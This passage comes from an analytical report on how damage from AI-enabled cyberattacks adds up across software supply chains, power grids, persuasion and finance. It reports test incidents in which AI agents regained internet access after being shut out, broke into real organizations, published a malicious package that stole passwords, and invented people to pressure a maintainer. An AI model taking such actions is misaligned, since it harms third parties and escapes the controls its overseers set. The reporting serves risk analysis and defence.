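OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided to let the test continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed the software store, OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' access. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet. Detection achieved little because the agents were shut out for only a few days.

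METR concludes that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, but nobody repeated the test with fewer agents or with agents that could not communicate, so the investigation does not show how their efforts combined. Seventy agents might have done as well as 700 if the attack depended on a few lucky discoveries, but much worse if it depended on total effort. METR also missed a small part of the activity and relied heavily on AI tools that it says are often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

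### Three organizations that Anthropic's models breached

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

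In one test, the model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other systems on the internet. It broke into one of them using basic methods and stopped when it concluded that the system was real. This resembles the weakest-target game, because the attacker needed only one success and any victim would do. The other systems were not necessarily secure, since scanning a system tests its security much less than attacking it does.

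Four of the six runs hit the same company, because the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. Those runs took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. They had a common cause, so counting them as four independent attacks would exaggerate how often such attacks happen. If all four copied the same records, they also did little more harm than one would have.

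The sixth run involved a piece of public software that reached 15 systems, which is a different kind of case.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This rate isn't the chance that a model will attack a real company when it gets the opportunity, because most runs did not contain the mistakes that led to these attacks. Even so, a low rate gives limited comfort to a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests and would regard one breach as serious.

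Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found a fourth case by September. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by July had noticed the intrusion, so other cases may still be unknown. Failed attempts also come to light late, if at all. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes apparent attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June, which the research group Transluce reported only in late September. Because the record is missing both successes and failures, nobody can estimate a general success rate from the published cases.

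### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
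| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says some outcomes depended narrowly on human vigilance.

The agent needed only one approval, so the best-shot rule describes its aim. The number of actions is a poor measure of how close it came to succeeding, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort and a single vigilant reviewer could defeat several of them at once. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

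AISI and Anthropic published further findings in October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The original attack was therefore typical of that model in that situation.

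How much safer the other models are depends on which rule applies. Suppose ten copies of a model independently reach the same point. With Mythos 5, about eight would begin an attack, and at least one almost certainly would. With a model that attacks 13% of the time, the average falls to 1.3 attacks, but the chance of at least one is still 75%. Using the safer model therefore cuts the expected number of attacks by 84%, but the chance of at least one by only about a quarter.

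These figures cover attempts, which may fail, as this one did. They also apply only once a run has reached a certain point, and few runs may get that far. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behavior is outside its test, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution.

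### Shared software

Three of these cases involved attacks on software that other people rely on. A typical program uses many packages, which are pieces of code that somebody else writes and maintains. The company that runs the program needs all of them to be clean. If the program uses 200 packages and each has an independent 0.1% chance of containing malicious code at some point in a year, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

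For the attacker, one package can reach everybody who installs it. Suppose a package has *N* users, the attacker gets malicious code into it with probability *q*, a fraction *f* of users run that code before anyone removes it, and each of them loses *L*. The expected damage is then

*q* × *f* × *N* × *L*.

A weakest link upstream therefore produces additive damage downstream. Better review of new code lowers *q*, and faster removal lowers *f*.

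The three attacks stopped at different points. In AISI's test, the maintainer rejected the code, so it never reached the project's users. During the ExploitGym tests, an agent replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's internal store with its own, but OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public Python package registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them. Mythos 5 stole passwords from that system and used them to reach more of the company's systems.

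At 15 systems an hour, a package that stayed up for a week would reach about 2,500 systems. This is probably a bad forecast, because automated scanners fetch new packages quickly and ordinary users may never install an unknown one. A popular package would reach far more. Losses may also be very unequal, as the security company's experience shows, so multiplying by an average *L* can hide most of the damage.

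Users of a software package are likely to free ride on the security work of its maintainer. If an attack on a package with 10,000 users led half of them to run malicious code before its removal, at a loss of $1,000 each, the total loss would be $5 million. Better review that cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.5% would save $25,000 in expected losses, or $2.50 per user. No user would pay for that review alone, and the maintainer who does it may get nothing.

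Software from suppliers can also be the easiest way into a well-protected company. In October 2026, the American security startup Cathedral claimed that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts the time at under 12 hours. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk*, a Romanian article relaying the Washington Post's account, lists meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and internal messages among what the agents could read.

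Anthropic disputes how far Cathedral got. It says that Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before using a flaw in a commercial application, and that it reached only some sales, personnel and IT systems. If this is right, secrecy depended on the weakest link, because Anthropic's stronger defenses held but did not protect the files that a supplier's weaker ones exposed. Other customers of the same application may have been vulnerable to the same attack, though Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaw. Playtech adds that the published details don't show how much of the work the agents did without human help.

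### Persuasion and false information

An AI system can also try to change what people believe. If it wants a password that any one of several employees could hand over, persuading one of them is enough. If it wants donations or sales, each person it persuades adds to the total. An election has a threshold, because a candidate who gains 10,000 votes and still loses has gained very little.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on individual persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a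 human. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in average attitude change (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them came back for eight hours of coaching based on the AI system that had beaten them, but still fell short by 4.1 points.

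The AI system's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It then used about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and more claims went with more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell why persuasion rose with the number of claims. Each claim might add a little, which would be summation inside a single conversation. A longer list might also be more likely to contain the one argument that moves a particular person, which would be best shot. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

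In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI system raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. If a million people responded in the same way, their gifts would add up to £147,000 more with the AI system than with the canvassers.

Most of the change in attitudes did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

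These numbers don't convert into votes, because the experiments did not measure voting and a person can move two points on a scale from 0 to 100 without changing sides. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in fifty makes a supporter of the leading candidate switch to the rival. The table shows how many conversations it would then take to change the winner in an electorate of a million.

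| Votes for the leading candidate | Switches needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 510,000 | 10,001 | About 500,000 |
| 500,500 | 501 | About 25,000 |

The campaign would have to talk to nearly every supporter of the leader in the first race, but only about one in twenty in the second. Each conversation has the same effect in both races, so even someone who had measured that effect precisely could not tell whether AI would decide an election without also knowing how close the race is and how many people the campaign can reach.

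Reaching people may be harder than persuading them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness when the aim is to influence a whole population. Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, discussing an earlier study of 76,977 British adults, similarly cautions that people may not be willing to hold long political conversations. Rival campaigns could also use the same tools and cancel out some of each other's gains. If both relied on the same AI company, that company could give one an advantage by deciding which positions its model will argue for.

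A panic also has a threshold, but people reach it partly by watching one another. Suppose a town's filling station has enough fuel for 30 extra customers a day. If a false report of a shortage brings in 25, the only harm is a longer queue. If it brings in 31, the station runs out, the report becomes true, and people who never believed it now have a good reason to look for fuel. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how individuals responded to private conversations, so their results can help estimate how many people a false report might persuade at first, but not how many others would follow them.

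## AI attacks on power, water and other infrastructure

If towns have their own pumps, shutting down one town's waterworks doesn't cut off the next town's water, so the total damage is the sum of the damage to each town. In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). Some areas lost water pressure and others flooded. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

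Hospitals are separate too, but they rely on one another's spare beds. Suppose a city has ten hospitals, each with 100 beds, 85 of them occupied. If one hospital closes, its 85 patients fit into the 135 free beds elsewhere. If two close, there are only 120 free beds for their 170 patients, so 50 patients are left without a bed.

The parts of a power grid depend on one another even more closely. When a power line fails, the electricity it carried shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. Engineers call this a cascade.

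### The N−1 rule

Grid operators guard against cascading failures with the N−1 rule. A grid with *N* components must keep working after the loss of any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a generator.

Suppose a city needs 300 megawatts and gets it through three power lines, each of which can carry 150. Normally each line carries 100. If one fails, the other two carry 150 each and the city still gets all the power it needs. If a second fails, the last line would have to carry 300, twice its limit, so protective equipment disconnects it and the city loses power.

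A grid that meets the N−1 rule is therefore a threshold system. If it followed the weakest-link rule, the first failure would black out the city.

The rule works better against accidents than against attacks. If each of the three lines fails at random once a year and takes a day to repair, two of them will be out together about once every 60 years. An attacker with access to two lines can switch both off within seconds. After a first failure, operators reroute power so that the grid can survive another, but they can't do this in time if the second failure comes seconds later.

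The N−1 rule is also based on the number of components lost, not the number of breaches an attacker needs to disable them. If one control computer operates all three lines, a single breach can disconnect them all. The computer is then a weakest link in the city's supply, even though the lines still form a threshold system.

### What a connection is worth

Losing one part of a network can also cut other parts off from each other. Dziubiński and Goyal (2017), in *How do you defend a network?*, account for this loss by valuing a network as the sum of the values of its connected groups of nodes. In a power grid, the nodes could be substations or power stations. A group's value depends only on its size, and each extra node adds more than the one before. In their example, a group of *x* nodes is worth *x*², so four connected nodes are worth 16, while four isolated nodes are worth only 4 in total.

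In the example, a central node links three others in a star. If an end node fails, the remaining three are still connected and worth 9, so the loss is 7. If the central node fails, the three isolated nodes that remain are worth 3, so the loss is 13. If damage were additive and all nodes were equally valuable, both failures would cause the same loss.

The same valuation shows the benefit of a second route. The table also includes a ring of six nodes, each linked to the nodes on either side.

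| Network and value | Nodes lost | What remains | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star of four, 16 | One end node | One group of three | 7 |
| Star of four, 16 | The central node | Three single nodes | 13 |
| Ring of six, 36 | Any one node | One group of five | 11 |
| Ring of six, 36 | Two neighbors | One group of four | 20 |
| Ring of six, 36 | Two opposite nodes | Two groups of two | 28 |

No single failure can split the ring, but two failures on opposite sides split it and do more than twice as much damage as one. An attacker who can choose where to strike will prefer two opposite points to two neighboring ones.

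Dziubiński and Goyal acknowledge that their valuation of a network depends only on the sizes of its connected groups. It doesn't include the amount of power on each line, so it can measure the value lost when a network splits but can't predict a cascade.

### Two attacks and an accident

Two attacks on power systems and one accidental blackout had very different effects.

| Event | What attackers breached | Who lost power |
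|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three distribution companies | About 225,000 customers |
| Poland, December 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants and a manufacturer | Nobody |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Nothing | Almost everyone on the mainland |

In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway describe how attackers took over the control systems of Ukrainian companies that deliver electricity to homes and businesses. The attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at one substation after another, cutting off the customers each one served. The damage was roughly additive, because the outages did not cascade through the national grid. But a single breach of a company's control system let the attackers reach many of its substations. Staff restored power within hours by switching equipment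 on by hand.

The Polish attacks took place in freezing weather on December 29, 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes how the attackers damaged control equipment at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska adds that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The attack therefore stayed below the threshold for destabilizing the grid, but the cost of replacing equipment rose with each substation damaged.

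The attackers also tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Signs of an intrusion there went back several months, but security software blocked the destructive program when it began to run.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explained how the attackers had reached a second heat and power plant from a wind farm. Both sites used a private mobile network that a grid company ran to communicate with its equipment, and a configuration error let any device on the network contact any other. The attackers found a controller at the plant that still had its default password, and spent a week exploring the plant's network from there. They then stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The plant's operators reset the controllers and reloaded backups, and no customers lost heat or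 electricity.

The breach therefore spread between two sites even though the power failure did not. A map of the power lines would not have shown the connection, because it ran through the mobile network. An analysis of how a grid might fail needs to include both kinds of link.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 was a true cascade. The Spanish government's investigation found no evidence of a cyberattack. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to excessive voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Some of these generators had been helping to keep the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. More than 2 gigawatts of generation disconnected in about 20 seconds, and the system collapsed a few seconds later. The Spanish investigation also found that the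 grid had too little voltage control available that day.

The N−1 rule offers limited protection against a chain like this, because each loss makes the next more likely. An attacker who triggered the first few disconnections under the same conditions would not have to breach the other power stations. But the attacker would have to strike when the grid was already close to its limit, and the same attack on another day might achieve nothing.

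None of these events shows an autonomous AI attacker. The Ukrainian attack came years before AI systems could do anything similar, and the Iberian blackout had no attacker. CERT Polska attributes the Polish attacks to a single group, and Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that the activity matches a group linked to Russia. The attackers automated some of the damage to the farms. They attacked devices in order of network address, and when one attack failed, they skipped the remaining addresses in that part of the network. This looks more like a simple script than an AI agent that adapts to what it finds.

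### How well AI systems attack industrial controls

Besides The Last Ones, AISI has a simulated industrial attack called "Cooling Tower". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* says it has seven steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete it, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 also failed. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

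The earlier failure was weak evidence that the model lacked industrial skills, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching the industrial equipment. The later success has the same limits as the results on The Last Ones: the model faced no defenders and started with access to the network.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on attacks against programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run pumps, valves and heaters. The researchers connected real controllers from four manufacturers to simulated industrial processes, such as heating a liquid or filling a set of tanks. Each of five AI models had up to an hour and 100 actions to push a process into a hazardous state and keep it there for 30 seconds. The model could already reach the controller over the network, knew the goal and could watch the process, but it had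 to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values to change.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the hazardous state for 30 seconds | 75 |

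The overall success rate was 31%, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 (19%). As with a long chain of attack steps, the relative gap widens when an attacker needs several successes. With one independent attempt at each of three sites, a model that succeeds 79% of the time would disrupt all three about half the time, and one that succeeds 19% of the time would do so less than 1% of the time.

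Changing a value often caused no harm, because the controller kept correcting the process. But the built-in protection left gaps. In the heating task, the hazardous state began at 130°C, while emergency cooling started only above 135°C. Of the 36 runs that changed a relevant value in this task, 20 succeeded.

More information about the process also helped the attackers. In a comparison on two of the controllers, attacks that made a relevant change succeeded 64% of the time with the extra information, up from 44% without it. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that access to detailed monitoring data not automatically include permission to change settings. They did not test this or any other defense, and no human operators were there to respond. Because the processes were simulated, the results don't show whether real equipment would have broken.

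Booz Allen used a larger network and real machinery in its test, building an isolated copy of a factory network in Virginia with hundreds of devices and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek article about the study, reports that the firm used two leading models but does not name them. The models received general instructions and the boundaries of the network, but no technical documents. They achieved all eight of the firm's objectives, including taking control of the arm and moving it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defenses to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes.

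The models needed human approval before they exploited a flaw or moved anything, so they were not fully autonomous. They achieved eight objectives, but calling that a 100% success rate would require a count of every attempt. The test is more useful for showing how far one breach can reach. A model found a computer that had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. From there it could have sent commands to the controllers while showing false readings to the operators.

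Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes tests by the security company Frenos. The three best models wrote workable plans to attack water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, and the best downloadable model did so in 36.2%. But the models worked from information that Frenos supplied, and they sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have.

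There is less evidence from real attacks. In Mexico, an attacker used Claude to explore the networks of several government organizations, and Claude identified a water-management interface as a possible route to the industrial equipment. Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, according to Help Net Security.

### Common equipment and local variety

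A system that can survive a few losses is mainly in danger from breaches at many sites at once, and common equipment makes those more likely. Every Polish farm in the attack had the same brand of firewall and remote-access device. Each farm's login page was open to the internet and didn't require a second proof of identity. CERT Polska also notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. One stolen password may therefore open many sites, as one flaw in shared software can.

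The value of using a variety of products depends on how often the attacker finds flaws. Suppose a grid has 300 equal wind farms and fails if it loses more than 40 at once. If all the farms use the same remote-access product, one flaw is enough to bring down the grid. If they split almost equally among eight products, one flaw exposes at most 38 farms, so the attacker needs flaws in two products. The table assumes that the attacker has the same independent chance of finding a usable flaw in each product.

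| Chance of a flaw in each product | Chance of grid failure with one product | Chance of grid failure with eight products |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |

Variety protects this grid against an attacker who rarely finds flaws, but makes it more vulnerable to one who finds them often. If AI makes flaws easier to find, variety alone could become a poor defense, but more spare capacity would help. If the grid could lose 120 farms without failing, the attacker would need flaws in four of the eight products. Even with a 20% chance of a flaw in each, the grid would fail about 6% of the time, compared with 20% if every farm used the same product.

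Variety also forces an attacker to learn how each site works. At some Polish sites, the computers that display a substation's status survived because they had non-standard passwords that the attackers failed to guess. At the second heat and power plant, the attackers failed to connect to some motor controls because they tried the wrong network port.

An AI attacker might recover from such mistakes more easily. In Booz Allen's test, a model that had edited the wrong version of the operators' display noticed that nothing had changed, found the right version and tried again. But differences in equipment still slowed the models in *PLCBench*. When Zhou and colleagues gave them simulated controllers that all used one common communication method, every run changed a relevant value, compared with 57% of runs on the four real controllers. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Siemens controller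 but only 6 of 12 on the Mitsubishi. Because the model succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process, Zhou and colleagues regard unfamiliar equipment as "eroding friction" rather than a lasting barrier.

Manual operation is harder for software to overcome, because a remote attacker, however capable, cannot operate a switch that must be turned by hand. In one of Booz Allen's runs, a local control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Staff in Ukraine and at the second Polish plant also limited the damage by working on the equipment directly.

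Manual recovery depends on people noticing the attack and getting to the equipment. The staff at the Polish plant first blamed contractors doing maintenance there, and began restoring the controllers while the attacker was still in the network. Substations like those at the Polish farms usually have no staff on site. If a crew needs four hours per substation, including travel, ten crews can restore 30 substations in 12 hours, but need five days of continuous work to restore 300.

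## AI attacks on the financial system

A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment remotely, while a damaged substation needs a repair crew on site. But banks are vulnerable to panic in a way that power companies are not, because worried depositors can bring down a sound bank by withdrawing their money.

An attack on finance can do harm in three ways, each with its own rule.

| What the attacker hits | How the harm combines |
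|---|---|
| Customers' accounts or one firm's money | Summation: losses add up, and firms or their insurers can usually absorb them |
| A payment, clearing or cloud service that many firms use | Weakest link if the service has no substitute, best shot if it has one |
| Confidence in banks or markets | Threshold: a run starts once enough people expect others to leave |

If a payment needs a payment network, a clearing house and a cloud provider, losing any one of them stops it. (A clearing house works out what each firm owes the others before money moves.) If a second network can carry the same payment, only one of the two networks has to work.

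### Fraud and theft

Suppose a bank has a million customers, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of losing $2,000 to fraud in a year. If the bank refunds them all, it should expect to pay $10 million, and the actual total will almost always be within $0.5 million of that, so it can treat fraud as a running cost. If AI doubled the number of successful frauds, the cost would rise to $20 million but still be predictable.

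In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make fraud easier through fabricated voices and videos, false identities and messages tailored to each victim. They give no figures for the resulting losses, but they cite a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which activity by attackers who use AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. They also warn that fraud on a large enough scale could damage trust in payments, in which case the total harm would exceed the sum of the individual losses.

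Thefts from single firms can be much larger. In February 2016, thieves used the Bangladeshi central bank's access to SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment orders, to request transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed held back most of the orders, but *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) reports that over $100 million left the account. About $20 million went to Sri Lanka and was returned after a misspelling in the recipient's name raised suspicion. About $81 million reached the Philippines.

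The thieves needed only one way into the payment system, but their gains then depended on how many orders got through. Checks that stopped about nine tenths of the money therefore prevented about nine tenths of the damage. Blocking the same share of a spy's attempts to steal a single secret would not have reduced the damage proportionally, because the spy needs only one success. An AI system that writes fluent English would probably not have misspelled the name, so banks need checks that don't rely on spotting such mistakes, for example a delay on unusually large payments to new recipients.

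### The same loss in one payment hub

Suppose thieves take $500 million from a financial system with a hundred banks, each with $20 million in spare cash. If the banks share the loss equally, each loses $5 million and can still pay its bills.

Suppose instead that the thieves take the $500 million from a hub that passes payments between the banks. Each bank pays $30 million into the hub in the morning and relies on receiving $30 million in the afternoon to pay its own bills. The hub stops all payments while its staff find out what is missing. Each bank has only $20 million to spare, so all hundred banks fall $10 million short and miss payments.

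The banks' final loss is smaller than in the first case. If the hub has $100 million of its own to put toward the theft, the banks lose the remaining $400 million, or $4 million each. They could easily bear that loss, but they run out of cash before the hub reopens. If they had split their payments equally between two separate hubs, a stoppage at one would have left each bank waiting for only $15 million, and none would have missed a payment.

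### A simulated outage at a large bank

Eisenbach and colleagues estimated how such a shortage might spread through real banks. They used 2018 data from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day. In their main scenario, a cyberattack stops one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a day, though it can still receive them. Money piles up there while other banks run short. They count another bank as impaired if its reserves, the money it holds at the Federal Reserve, end the day more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days.

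On average, 6% of institutions became impaired, but these held 38% of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. The share of assets is much higher because the largest banks mostly pay one another. The later journal version, by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), reports an average of 31% of the network.

The study's other scenarios show what makes the damage larger:

- **Shared suppliers.** When the attack disabled a technology provider that served several large and medium-sized banks, 60% of bank assets were in impaired banks. This figure seems to include the provider's own clients.
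- **Timing.** Attacks on days that are usually busy had about 11% more impact than on an average day. Attacks on days when the target bank itself had large payments had about 25% more, and attacks on the worst possible days had 63% more.
- **Duration.** The total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth.

Simultaneous attacks on a well-chosen group of small US banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could also have impaired one of the top five banks on 23 of the year's 250 business days. When the groups could also include US branches of foreign banks, this was possible on 180 days, and on most of those days attacking one or two institutions was enough. But Eisenbach and colleagues chose the groups with full knowledge of each day's payments, which a real attacker would probably not have.

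In another version, banks stopped sending money once their payments exceeded their receipts by more than they had at any time in 2018. This raised the average share of impaired banks only slightly, because a bank that holds back money protects itself while harming others. But the withheld payments came to about three quarters of a day's US economic output.

In the simulation, one bank's failure to pay left most institutions unimpaired, so the simulation does not follow a pure weakest-link rule. A bank becomes impaired only if the missing payments exceed its own cushion. Impairment does not mean bankruptcy, because the missing money still exists and would normally arrive later. If it never arrived, the worst-hit 5% of impaired banks would lose at least 37% of their tier-1 capital, the main fund that absorbs their losses.

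The main scenario also assumes that neither the other banks nor the authorities respond. It therefore shows how far an outage could spread, but not how likely an attacker is to cause one.

### When depositors watch one another

Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors with $100,000 each. It holds $20 million in cash, plus loans that will eventually repay $85 million, so it can pay everyone if it has time. But if it has to sell loans immediately, it gets only 60 cents for each dollar they would repay.

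If 200 depositors leave, the bank can pay them in cash. If 250 leave, it has to sell some loans at a loss but can still repay everyone else. If 300 leave, it ends up about $1.7 million short, and those who stayed bear the loss. The bank can't repay everyone once more than 275 leave, so a depositor who expects that should leave too, even if the rumor that started the withdrawals is false.

The threshold is lower if the bank is already in trouble. It falls to 215 departures if $4 million of the bank's loans have gone bad. A false report could therefore start a run in a bad year even if it would be harmless in a calm one. Adrian and colleagues similarly warn that AI-generated disinformation could make investors in stressed markets more likely to follow one another.

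Unlike an ordinary rumor, a cyberattack may also stop depositors from withdrawing. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that this weakens the incentive to be first in line. But customers may then withdraw from other parts of the same bank, or from healthy banks, if they don't know how far the attack has spread.

### What can stop the spread

Central bank lending works well against a shortage of cash. In the run with 300 departures, the central bank could lend the bank $10 million against its loans. The bank would then not have to sell any loans, and the $85 million it eventually collects on them would cover both the $10 million and the $70 million it still owes depositors. In the hub example, lending each of the hundred banks $10 million would prevent all the missed payments.

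But lending doesn't replace stolen money or repair a bank's computers. If thieves took $6 million from the bank in the run example, it would owe more than it owned, and a loan would only delay its failure. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore suggest that authorities might also need to declare a bank holiday, which closes banks while staff restore their systems, or publicly confirm which banks are unaffected.

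Trading halts also give people time to check whether an alarming report is true. US stock exchanges generally pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. A pause is less useful if the report is true or if staff need days to check it. Investors who expect a halt may also sell sooner, because they can't sell during it.

Reversing a payment can make the loss from a theft temporary. Banks can often reverse card payments, but Fedwire payments are final. This makes theft harder to undo, but it also lets a bank spend the money it receives without worrying that the sender will take it back. Delaying suspicious payments before they become final avoids some of this conflict, but the delay has to be long enough for staff to notice an intrusion. CrowdStrike reported that attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they breached to others on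 the same network.

A backup provider turns a weakest-link system into a best-shot one only if it has enough capacity and doesn't fail for the same reason as the main provider. Two private systems, CHIPS and CLS, reduce the cash that banks need by offsetting their payments against one another. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if these systems failed and banks used Fedwire instead, the extra payments would average about three times the banks' daily reserves. Banks might therefore not have enough cash to use Fedwire, even if it were working perfectly.

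Backups invite free riding, as best-shot goods usually do. Eisenbach and colleagues expect a backup facility to cost any single bank more than the bank would gain, so the public would have to provide it. Each bank may also rely on the others to monitor a supplier they all use.

### What regulators said in 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) applies weakest-link reasoning to individual firms. It argues that an attacker needs only one overlooked weakness, while defenders have to find and fix many, including those in their suppliers' software.

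The Bank describes three scenarios for the financial system that follow different rules. In the best case, firms fix flaws fast enough to keep incidents manageable, so the total damage stays close to the sum of the damage at each firm. In the middle case, large firms defend themselves well, but a breach or precautionary shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts several firms at once. In the worst case, attackers exploit similar flaws at many firms, and uncertainty about the damage weakens confidence, which adds a threshold effect.

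Other bodies also worry most about shared technology. Adrian and colleagues think the main danger is the speed with which AI can find and exploit flaws in software that many firms use, rather than new kinds of attack. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that incidents could spread through payment and clearing systems and undermine public confidence.

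Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. In an August letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies, he called cyber risk the most immediate concern from the newest AI models (FSB, 2026). The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that he asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several companies or in technology they share.

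None of these bodies names an aggregation rule, but their advice fits three of them:

- **Fix every flaw quickly (weakest link).** According to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*, Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that lack of access to Anthropic's Mythos model doesn't excuse slow patching.
- **Limit how far an intruder can get (summation).** Adrian and colleagues recommend dividing networks so that a breach in one part doesn't expose the rest. This keeps losses separate, so that they add up instead of spreading.
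- **Prepare a substitute (best shot).** The Bank of England is considering a "stand-in facility" that would provide a minimum level of service if a firm's own systems failed.

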